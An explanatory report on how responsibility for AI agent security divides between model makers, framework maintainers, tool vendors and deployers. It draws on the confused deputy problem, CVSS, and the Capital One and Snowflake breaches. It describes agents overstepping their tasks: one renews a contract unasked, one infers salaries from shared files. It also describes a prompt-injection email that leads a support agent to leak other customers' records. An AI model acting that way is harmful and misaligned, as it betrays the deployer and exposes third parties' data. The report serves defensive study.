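# Who answers for a security flaw and who answers for its blast radius: AI models, agent frameworks and tool integrations

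## Flaws, reach and blast radius

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses other software to complete a task. If an attacker gains control of an agent, the damage depends on the weakness that let the attacker in and on how much the agent can access. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm an attacker can do after gaining control. Different organisations often control the weakness and the blast radius, because a company that deploys an agent usually assembles it from parts that others made and then connects it to its own email, records and payment systems. Vendors, standards bodies and legislators disagree about who should answer for each.

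### A support agent and a hostile email

In a hypothetical case, a mail-order retailer wants software to answer its support email. It buys access to a language model from a model provider and downloads a free, open-source agent framework maintained by volunteers. The framework passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The retailer also buys a software vendor's connector, which links the agent to the customer database with a stored credential. The retailer's engineers set up the connector in an afternoon and give it a credential that can read all 500,000 customer records, although answering one complaint requires only one of them.

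An attacker then emails the support address. The message looks like an ordinary complaint, but it also contains instructions for the agent to look up other customers and send back their details, and the agent complies.

The model provider, the framework's maintainers and the connector vendor are the makers here, since each built a component. The retailer is the deployer because it put the agent into use and connected it to its own data. The customers whose records leaked are third parties, who neither built nor deployed anything.

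The incident raises two questions of responsibility, one about the weakness that let an email take over the agent and the other about the agent's access to every record. The retailer will want to focus on the model, and the model provider on the credential. Both have a point, because a change to either would have altered the outcome. If the model had ignored the attacker's text, nothing would have leaked, however broad the credential. Confining the credential to the sender's own record would have limited the exposure to one record at most, whatever the model did with the email.

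### The flaw

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a component that lets someone make it do something its operator did not authorise. The retailer's agent was open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email containing instructions to forward recent messages to an outside address.

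The cause is how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that developers join their own instructions and the untrusted content into a single prompt. The model then predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the whole prompt. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the retailer's instructions and the attacker's, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

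Even when the mechanism is understood, it is hard to say whose flaw it is. The model followed the email, the framework placed the email in the same prompt as the retailer's instructions, and the retailer pointed the agent at an inbox that anyone can write to. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, attributes an injection's success both to how the agent interprets the content and to the controls its environment enforces. By that account, the retailer's database permissions help determine whether the attack works, as well as how much damage it does.

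### Reach and least privilege

A component's reach is all the data and systems it can access, and all the actions it can perform, with the permissions and connections it has. The retailer's agent can access 500,000 records and send email to any address, and the attacker needed no second break-in to use that reach. David C describes the worst case of an injection as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, likewise describes the data an agent can reach as the natural target of injection. It adds that when an agent has broader permissions than any single task requires, one compromised step can lead to access far beyond the original request.

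In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder claimed that its main benefit was limiting the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

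The emphasis on accidents suits agents because an agent with wide reach can do harm without any attacker. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analyst article on accountability for agents, describes an agent that has a valid identity, approved access to customer records and permission to send email, but sends sensitive records to the wrong person.

For the retailer, least privilege might mean a credential that returns only the record of the customer whose complaint is open. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to query the database, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have none either. Under this rule, the agent could not look up the order that a real customer is complaining about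 until another system had established who wrote the email. Deployers who grant broad access are often avoiding that extra work.

### When a grant of access creates the flaw

Attributing flaws to makers and reach to deployers does not always work. A "nearly true story" in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows why. It takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it write the statistics file, they gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler wrote over it and the billing information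 was lost.

Hardy asks who is to blame. The code that wrote the output to a file of the user's choice was correct when its author wrote it. Checking for the billing file by name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Hardy concludes that the code became wrong when the engineers added the permission. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from both the user and Tymshare and could not keep the two apart. Engineers now use "confused deputy" for any program that has legitimate authority and can be induced by someone with less authority to misuse that authority.

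The retailer's agent fits the description because the email's sender had no right to see the database, but the agent did and used the retailer's authority for the sender's purpose. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token, called a capability, for each file. The capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so the user's authority and the company's never mix. David C thinks this kind of remedy is hard to apply to language models and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

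Hardy's diagnosis makes it hard to assign blame simply, because someone changed what the faulty code could access without changing the code itself. Similarly, a model that reads hostile email can produce an odd reply when it has no tools, but it can cause a data breach when the retailer's connector is attached, even though the provider shipped the same model in both cases.

### Four parts, several owners

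Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, and divides it into four parts: model, harness, tools and environment. This division helps trace ownership because more than one party usually contributes to each part. In the retailer's case, ownership is divided as follows.

| Part | What it covers | Who makes it | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that interprets text and chooses steps | The model provider | Which model to buy |
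| Harness | The instructions and guardrails around the model, and the software that applies them | The framework's maintainers | The instructions, and which guardrails to switch on |
| Tools | Services the agent can use, here the database connector and email | The connector vendor and the email supplier | Which tools to attach, and with what credential |
| Environment | Where the agent runs, and the files and systems it can access there | The retailer, on its own servers | Nearly everything |

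Anthropic warns that a well-trained model can still be attacked through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic makes models, so it has an interest in drawing attention to other components as well, but the retailer's case supports its warning.

Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails that a model operates under. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security chiefs, uses it to mean the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The difference affects who is responsible, because volunteers may have written the software while the retailer wrote the instructions. OpenAI also cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the systems around it, so a retailer that installs a framework still has to isolate the agent.

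The table would look different if the retailer had rented a finished agent. OpenAI distinguishes agents that an enterprise runs on its own infrastructure from those that a platform operates for it. The operator of a rented agent does more to secure the service and isolate customers from one another, and it must protect any credentials it stores. The enterprise must still limit and check the access it grants.

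### Three measures of what an agent can do

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. This is close to what "reach" means in this report. The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible despite enforced security controls. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

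A limit reduces the effective blast radius only if it is enforced. Suppose the retailer's instructions tell the agent never to disclose one customer's details to another. That instruction may make a leak less likely, but it doesn't reduce the effective blast radius, because an agent under an attacker's influence can disregard it. A database limit of 20 records an hour does reduce it, because the limit holds whatever the agent attempts. OpenAI makes the same distinction between instructions, which may guide behaviour, and independent controls, which provide containment by limiting the damage after a compromise.

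OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send that way, but the agent has still read the sensitive data and could leak it by another route it has permission to use. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent receives and the effects it can have.

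At the retailer, an approval step on outgoing email would have given an employee the chance to stop the reply. But the agent would still have held other customers' details, perhaps with access to a web-browsing tool or a shared log file. A deployer that counts the approval step as full containment has mistaken the maximum completed effect of one action for the blast radius of the whole agent.

### The arithmetic of expected loss

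A standard piece of risk arithmetic ties flaw and reach together:

expected loss = probability of compromise × size of loss

Flaws mostly determine the probability of a compromise, and the blast radius determines the size of the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's agent has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year and that a leak of all 500,000 records would cost $10 a record, or $5 million. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000 a year.

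The model provider could cut the probability. If better training made compromise ten times less likely, the sum would become

0.002 × $5,000,000 = $10,000.

The retailer could cut the size. If it narrowed the credential to the 50,000 customers with an open order, the sum would become

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000.

The provider's improvement and the retailer's are worth the same on average, but their effects differ when an attack succeeds. The attack still costs $5 million after the provider's improvement, which could bankrupt a small retailer, but $500,000 after the retailer's.

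Repeated attempts are another reason to reduce the blast radius. An agent that reads public email faces many attacks, and only one has to succeed. If 200 hostile emails arrive in a year and each has a one in 10,000 chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If each has a one in 100 chance, the probability is about 87%, and making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would lower it only to about 18%. When attempts are frequent and the model is weak, better training reduces the yearly risk by less than the model's test scores suggest, while a narrower credential limits the damage from a successful attack just as much however many attempts there are.

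The probability of a successful attack and the size of its blast radius are not fully independent. Anthropic observes that a more open environment gives attackers more entry points and that more tools let them do more once inside. Connecting the agent to another inbox or a shared folder can increase both probability and size, and the deployer makes that decision. So assigning probability to makers and size to deployers is only roughly right.

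### How security scoring separates the two

People who rate ordinary software vulnerabilities already make a similar distinction. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a severity scale from 0 to 10 maintained by the non-profit organisation FIRST. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has analysts rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the "vulnerable system", which contains the weakness, and for any "subsequent system" affected downstream. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that version 4.0 introduced these two impact groups and dropped the older "scope" metric.

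CVSS also divides the work of scoring. The organisation that maintains the product, or an outside assessor, supplies the base metrics, which assume a reasonable worst case across all the places the product might run. The organisation that uses the product supplies the environmental metrics, which adjust the score for its own set-up. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator privileges by default, so a compromise would rate "high" on every impact metric. A customer that chooses to run the service with reduced privileges may lower each of those ratings to "low", even though the flaw is the same.

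CVSS draws its boundary between systems by security domain, which does not exactly match the distinction between flaw and reach. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) considers a web application whose weakness exposes the database behind it. If the two share credentials, the guide usually treats them as one system and counts the loss of the data as impact on the vulnerable system itself. Some of what this discussion calls reach is therefore scored as part of the flaw. An analyst could treat the retailer's agent and its database as one system because the agent holds a standing credential for the database, or as two because the database also serves the web shop and the warehouse.

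The guide's advice on software libraries also bears on agent frameworks, because both are code that others build into their products. An analyst who scores a library on its own has to guess how people will use it, and should assume it runs with high privileges if some users might run it that way. Anyone who scores a particular product containing the library must reassess the flaw for that product, and the score can be as low as zero if the product never calls the faulty function. Likewise, a flaw in the retailer's framework has no single severity. The maintainers can publish a worst case, but only the retailer can work out how severe the flaw is when its own system has a credential that opens 500,000 records.

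### Responsibility, accountability and liability

To "answer for" a flaw or its reach can mean being responsible, accountable or liable, terms that people often use interchangeably. The SiliconANGLE article distinguishes them: responsibility belongs to whoever performs a control or task, accountability belongs to whoever must answer for the result, and liability is the legal and contractual matter of who bears the cost. The article comes from analysts whose sponsors include many of the security vendors they discuss, but OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, also calls the three terms "closely related yet different".

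In the retailer's case, responsibility, accountability and liability can each fall on a different party. The connector vendor may be responsible for storing the credential safely. The retailer is accountable to its customers, who gave it their details and have probably never heard of the vendor. Liability depends on the contracts and the law, and could fall on the retailer, a maker, an insurer or the customers, if nobody compensates them.

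Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up the three. OpenAI, which sells models to deployers, writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". By the definitions above, that is a statement about accountability. It does not settle which controls the model provider must operate or who pays when one of them fails.

Computer security has long traced accountability through the "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. The retailer's database log will show that the connector's credential read the records, which makes the agent the principal. An agent cannot answer to a customer or pay compensation, so the log entry has to be traceable to a person or an organisation. OpenAI accordingly recommends giving each agent an identity distinct from any employee's and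 keeping records that tie each action to the person who started the task. Such records can establish under whose authority the agent acted, but not whether that authority or the flaw should weigh more in deciding who bears the loss.

There are three views on who answers for the damage. Some hold that whoever grants access does, because that party decided how much a compromised agent could access. Others hold that whoever made the flaw does, because the access would have done no harm without it. Still others hold that the party at each layer answers for its own controls, an approach that cloud providers and their customers adopted earlier. *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong?* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends this approach to a five-layer framework with exactly one responsible party for each component.

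## How cloud providers and customers divided the two

The idea that whoever runs a layer answers for its controls comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent servers, storage or finished software instead of running their own. Cloud providers publish a "shared responsibility model" that divides security duties between themselves and their customers. They have used it for more than a decade, and some very large data thefts have tested it in that time. The best documented happened at the bank Capital One in 2019, and a series of thefts from customers of the data company Snowflake followed in 2024.

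### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides security between itself and its customers in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware, software, networking and buildings that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and the amount of work depends on what the customer rents.

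A customer that rents a server through Amazon Web Services' (AWS) EC2 service must install operating system security updates, maintain its applications and configure the firewall AWS supplies. AWS maintains the physical machine and the virtualisation software that lets several customers share it. If the customer rents managed storage such as S3 instead, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform. The customer still manages its data, chooses how to encrypt it and sets permissions with AWS's tools.

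Unlike AWS's text, Microsoft's version of the model covers finished software, such as web-based email, where the vendor also runs the application. Customers remain responsible under Microsoft's model for their data and user accounts, whichever type of service they rent.

| Kind of service | What the provider runs | What the customer runs | Who sets accounts and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | Buildings, hardware, virtualisation layer | Operating system, applications, firewall settings | The customer |
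| Managed storage | Buildings, hardware, operating system, platform | Its data and encryption choices | The customer |
| Finished software | Everything up to and including the application | Its data and whatever settings the vendor offers | The customer |

A customer that moves from rented servers to finished software hands over more of the work of finding and repairing flaws, but it remains responsible for deciding who and what can access its data. The shared responsibility model is therefore mostly a rule about access, and the rule makes sense because AWS can't know which of a bank's employees or programs need to read which files.

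AWS also lists some "shared" controls, including security updates, configuration and staff training. The word is a little misleading, since each side does this work separately, with AWS updating its own infrastructure and customers updating their own operating systems. The division doesn't cover a service's default settings or how the service should handle predictable customer mistakes. It also doesn't settle who pays for a loss, and AWS tells customers that their responsibilities depend partly on the law that applies to them.

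### A firewall with the run of the storage

Capital One began moving its credit card data to AWS in 2015. On 22 and 23 March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied the personal data of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians, according to the Quebec Court of Appeal's *Royer c. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* (2025). The bank had collected the data over 14 years. The plaintiffs say that it kept records even on people whose applications it had refused, and that neither company noticed the theft until 17 July, when another hacker wrote to Capital One about it. The bank told the public on 29 July.

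Thompson got in through a web application firewall, a program meant to filter out hostile traffic. Capital One had misconfigured it, so an outsider could make it send requests on their behalf. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is a case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the forged request carries the server's authority, not the attacker's.

One of the services the firewall could contact was AWS's metadata service. KrebsOnSecurity's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that this service gives a cloud server temporary information, including current credentials for whatever the server has permission to access. This spares programmers from storing passwords in their code. But in 2019 the service answered simple requests from the server without checking whether they were genuine or forged.

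What the credentials could do depended on their permissions, which Capital One had made very broad. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the firewall could list the files in any of the bank's storage "buckets" and read their contents. The firewall had no obvious need to read credit card applications in order to filter web traffic.

Under AWS's model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall's configuration and permissions, and Amazon was responsible for the metadata service. Better configuration would have blocked the route Thompson used, and a stricter metadata service would probably have withheld the credentials. Narrower permissions would have made the credentials nearly useless. Of the three changes, only narrower permissions would also have protected the data from an intruder who took over the firewall in some other way.

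### The complaint about Amazon's design

Amazon denied responsibility. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that AWS "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed" (quoted in Ramel, 2019). According to Amazon, the attacker got in through a misconfigured application, not the underlying infrastructure.

US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought the design was the problem. In October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether Amazon had committed an unfair business practice. They wrote that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable to request forgery, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. They attached an email as evidence that Amazon knew, and concluded that the company "shares some responsibility" for the theft. CIO Dive reports that they also claimed Google's and Microsoft's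 clouds had mandatory protections against such attacks and AWS did not.

Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden in a letter quoted by SecureWorld that Amazon believed the attacker used request forgery "after gaining access through the misconfigured firewall and having broader permissions". Amazon also said that it gave customers clear guidance on protecting themselves. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reported that when the senators wrote to the FTC, the company said request forgery was not the primary factor. The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the senators' letter and said nothing further.

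The two sides largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether a provider is responsible for a mistake it can see customers making. The senators' best evidence on that point is the comparison with Google and Microsoft, because it suggests that a safer design was practical before the theft. The D&O Diary's *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack* (2019) describes weaker evidence, an FBI allegation that Thompson had targeted more than 30 other organisations. If dozens of customers make similar mistakes, the product's design may be making the error more likely. But the allegation doesn't establish that they all made the same mistake as Capital One, and Amazon could answer that each had ignored the same guidance.

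Schmidt promised that AWS would begin scanning the public internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls and notifying their owners. According to MSSP Alert, AWS would also help customers give those firewalls the "least permissive permissions possible". Both tasks concern configuration and permissions, which the published model assigns to the customer.

In November 2019, less than a month after the senators' letter, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. In this version, a server had to obtain a session token before it could request credentials, a step that most forged requests cannot complete. Amazon had probably been working on the change for more than a month, so the timing is weak evidence that the senators influenced it.

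The new version was optional at first, and the old one stayed on unless the customer disabled it. In 2022 the monitoring company Datadog found that the great majority of the Amazon servers it examined still accepted the old kind of request. AWS began to make the stricter version the default for newly released types of server only in 2024, so for about five years Amazon left customers to switch on the remedy for its side of the problem.

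### What Capital One paid

The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined it $80 million in August of the following year. The OCC (2020) said Capital One had not established effective risk assessment before moving major operations to the cloud, and had not corrected the deficiencies in time. It counted the bank's efforts to notify customers in its favour. The fine fits the shared responsibility model well, since it treats the move to a provider as something the customer must manage. It is little evidence of whether Amazon was also at fault, because the OCC was acting as the bank's supervisor and its case concerned the bank's own conduct.

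Customers sued both companies in more than 60 US lawsuits, which a judicial panel combined in one federal court in Virginia (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2022). The settlement created a $190 million fund for a class of about 98 million people, slightly below the bank's original estimate of 100 million Americans.

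That comes to about $1.94 per person, before the $63.27 million the plaintiffs' lawyers requested in fees. However, only a small share of the class, hundreds of thousands of people, filed claims, and each could recover up to $25,000 in out-of-pocket losses. Every class member could also get at least three years of identity protection. One objector called the fund "absurdly low". The court replied that a settlement is a compromise, and that this one compared very favourably with those in other data breach cases.

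The order also requires Capital One, but not Amazon, to make agreed changes to its security practices. It approves a single fund without dividing the cost between the two companies.

### How courts treated the claims against Amazon

Capital One's customers had contracts with the bank but usually not with AWS. To recover damages from Amazon, they had to show that it had breached some other legal duty, and the obvious claim was negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

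In September 2020 the Virginia court let much of the case proceed. Mealey's (2020) reported that claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract survived in part or in full against Capital One and its cloud provider, Amazon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) noted that Amazon's relationship with the victims was only indirect. The court was deciding whether the complaint described a valid claim and had not yet weighed any evidence.

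Amazon then joined Capital One in asking the judge to reconsider. They argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered physical injury, while the victims' losses were economic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge refused, but later agreed to refer the question of a duty of care to Virginia's Supreme Court, which declined to take it. MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021) reports the plaintiffs' argument that Amazon had taken on a duty to protect their information and should have known of the threats to it.

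In July 2021, Amazon asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. The judge heard argument that September but had not ruled when the parties agreed terms in December. The American litigation therefore ended without a ruling on whether a cloud provider that met its responsibilities under the published division can be negligent towards its customer's customers.

Canadian courts have ruled differently on the same theft. In Ontario, a judge struck out the plaintiffs' claims against Capital One and Amazon, which included 19 causes of action. The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld that decision in *Del Giudice v. Thompson* (2024). On the claim for intrusion upon seclusion, a deliberate or reckless invasion of someone's privacy, it relied on its earlier rulings that a company does not itself intrude on anyone when an outsider hacks a database it operates. The Supreme Court of Canada refused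 to hear a further appeal and awarded costs to Capital One and Amazon. Ontario's decision is a weaker precedent for cloud providers than the result suggests, because the judge who struck out the claims also found that the pleadings "egregiously" broke the rules and had inflated an ordinary data breach claim into one for $240 billion.

Quebec's courts allowed a class action against both Capital One and Amazon. The province's statute on personal information makes any business responsible for protecting the personal information it holds, and requires security measures that are reasonable given the amount and sensitivity of that information. In the ruling, published in English by Quebec's legal information service (SOQUIJ, 2023), the trial-level judge considered that these provisions applied, at least at first glance, to both companies.

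According to the Quebec Court of Appeal, the judge based the finding of an arguable fault by Amazon mainly on the statute and on a commercial partnership between Amazon and Capital One to set up Cloud Custodian, a monitoring program that the plaintiffs say failed to detect the theft. Amazon did not contest that finding on appeal, only the damages, and it lost. The docket for *Michael Royer, et al. v. Capital One Bank (Canada Branch)* shows that the Supreme Court of Canada refused in March 2026 to hear appeals from either company.

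Plaintiffs in Quebec need only an arguable case to start a class action, and whether Amazon was at fault is still to be tried. Even so, the statute is a problem for the shared responsibility model. It puts a duty on whoever holds the data, which can mean both the bank that collected it and the company that stores it, whatever the two have agreed about who sets the permissions.

### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

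Companies use Snowflake to store and analyse large amounts of data. In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts. They stole records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers. Other victims included Ticketmaster and the bank Santander.

Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts with Snowflake, published its findings that June in *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*. It traced every incident it had handled to customers' stolen login details. Malicious software had collected many of them from people's computers, in some cases years earlier, and the customers had never changed the passwords. The affected accounts did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, so a password was enough. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they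 might be exposed.

Snowflake said it had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform had caused the thefts. Mandiant's findings support that statement, although Snowflake had hired the firm. The thieves logged in with valid passwords, which the software accepted as designed. Thieves have since used stolen connection credentials to enter other companies' systems through AI integrations in much the same way.

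By the usual division, the customers were responsible. They chose who had accounts, and they could have required a second factor through their own sign-in systems. But Snowflake's product had made it easy to go without one. Snowflake did not give administrators an option to make its own second factor mandatory for every user in an account until July 2024, after the thefts. In September it announced that the factor would be on by default for human users in accounts created from October. It later set out a plan to end password-only logins for existing customers as well.

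Snowflake had nearly 10,000 customers at the time, so the 165 warned organisations were fewer than 2% of them. Those 165 were the organisations whose data the thieves might have reached. They would not include a customer that had no second factor but whose passwords nobody had stolen, so the low share doesn't show that most customers secured their accounts well.

### Changed defaults and "shared fate"

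In both the Capital One and Snowflake breaches, the provider's published division of responsibility left the customer responsible for the settings that failed. Afterwards, the provider changed its product to make the same failure less likely. Critics can take the change as an admission of fault, and may ask why Snowflake didn't require a second factor in March if it could do so in October.

Providers reply that a better default is not an admission of fault. When AWS released the stricter metadata service, it described the old one as secure and the new one as an extra layer of defence against customers' errors. Similarly, under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defective design. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise leave a danger in place for fear that a repair would imply fault.

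The reply is right about fault. What was reasonable in March depends on what the provider knew then and how much a change would have disrupted its customers, some of whom run old programs that stop working when login rules tighten. But the same rule lets plaintiffs use the improvement for other purposes, including to show who controlled something or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point. A changed default is good evidence of both. Snowflake could change the default for every new account with one decision, whereas each customer had to notice the problem and then act separately.

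Most of the providers' changes, including new defaults, made a compromise less likely, but customers still largely controlled how much a compromise could expose. A second login factor would have stopped many of the Snowflake thieves from logging in, but it would not have reduced what a successful login could read. Likewise, the stricter metadata service makes a firewall's credentials harder to obtain but leaves the firewall's permissions as broad as the customer made them.

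Google has proposed a revision that it calls "shared fate". It argues that dividing the duties gives customers too little help with theirs, and that a provider should take an active interest in whether they succeed. The provider therefore offers secure default settings, configurations that customers can copy, and continuing advice. Google has also worked with the insurers Allianz and Munich Re on cyber insurance for its cloud customers, and the process includes an assessment of the customers' security settings.

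Google has a commercial interest in the idea, since it competes with larger cloud businesses and sells the services used to implement it. The revision also changes less than its name implies. Customers still control their data and permissions. The insurance moves some of the cost of a breach to insurers, but customers must buy the policy, and Google does not promise to cover the loss.

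## The view that whoever grants access answers for the damage

If whoever grants access answers for the damage, the retailer in the opening example answers for the leaked records, because it gave its agent a credential that could access all 500,000. Companies that sell models are among the main supporters of this view. OpenAI puts responsibility for the outcome on whoever deployed the agent. Anthropic writes that its safeguards, even together, "are not a guarantee", and asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and which environments they let it work in.

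Both companies benefit if customers bear the losses. But six national cyber agencies, which don't sell agents, also emphasise access. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

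These organisations all hold that the deployer controls how much damage a compromised agent can do, but none of them argues that makers have no duties. Anthropic says security depends on choices by every party, and the agencies give developers and vendors a long list of tasks.

### Knowing what is at stake

Deployers know things about their own business that makers don't. SiliconANGLE's analysts argue that a security platform may be able to see and stop an agent's actions, but only the customer knows which assets and processes matter most. A connector vendor, for example, can't easily tell whether a table of 500,000 rows holds customers' addresses or discontinued products.

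OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, so every component permits the payment. But the renewal commits the company to a new contract, which was never part of the agent's task, and only the company can set the limits of that task.

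Deployers can more easily identify what needs protecting than foresee how an agent will reach it. In a March submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to read every document it used. The deployer was still best placed to know that the offer letters were there, but it could not have seen the risk from a list of approved systems. OpenAI therefore advises deployers to test an agent's capabilities together as well as individually.

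A model provider has much less information about how its model will be deployed, because it sells the same model for very different uses. Anthropic points out that falling for an injection is the same failure whether the model is in a tight sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, or has broad file access and a store of credentials, but the consequences differ. Better training can't fully make up for the missing information, since whether an action is consequential often depends on facts about the deployment that are unavailable to the model.

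This also makes the risk hard to price. Suppose a provider has two customers, and each has a 2% chance of a compromise in a year. One customer's agent could cause a loss of $10,000 and the other's a loss of $5 million, so the expected losses are

0.02 × $10,000 = $200 and 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000.

A provider that had to cover both losses and could not tell the customers apart would need to add the average, $50,100, to each bill. The cautious customer would pay about 250 times the cost of its own risk and would probably leave. If each deployer instead answers for the damage its own agent's access allows, its costs match what it chose to expose.

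The pricing argument is weaker when the maker also runs the agent, because the maker can then see which connectors each customer has switched on. It may not know what the data is worth, but it could ask, as an insurer would, and charge more for riskier arrangements.

### Planning for attacks that succeed

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic told NIST that no model will ever be perfectly robust, and that security designs that depend on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. If some attacks will always succeed, somebody has to limit the harm they do, and the deployer can do that when it decides what access to grant.

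OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refund any customer can get. The cap limits the loss even when the worker believes a lie. An hourly limit on the retailer's database works the same way.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its models. The cap is still worth having for as long as the flaw exists, whoever is to blame for it. The objection matters more to the question of who pays for the remaining loss, because the retailer can't retrain a model it rents the way an employer can retrain a worker who keeps believing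 the same story.

Limiting access has some practical support. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), an interviewee named Wang says that narrow, short-lived credentials in cloud security materially reduced how far intruders could move and how much harm they did. Wang expects the same result with agents, which "simply cannot access what they were never granted".

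Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives a more detailed case in *Zero risk isn't the job*. Anthropic had built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the company's Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic upgraded the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human had arrived, then messaged a second agent, which could write code, to request a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

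Clinton concludes that deployers should limit access and actions rather than rely on what they believe a model can do. The limits held, since the change still needed human review. But Clinton also says that the contact between the two agents expanded the blast radius, and Anthropic had changed only the model. Anthropic was both maker and deployer. If an outside customer had deployed the agent, the maker's upgrade would have widened the effects of permissions the customer had already granted. The case is good evidence for limiting access, but weaker evidence that the deployer alone determines the damage.

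### Who benefits from wide access

Wide access saves the deployer time and money. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can work with little friction. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Since the organisation benefited from the broad access, it seems fair that it should also answer for the loss, particularly if the alternative is to hold responsible a volunteer who maintains a free framework and earned nothing from the arrangement.

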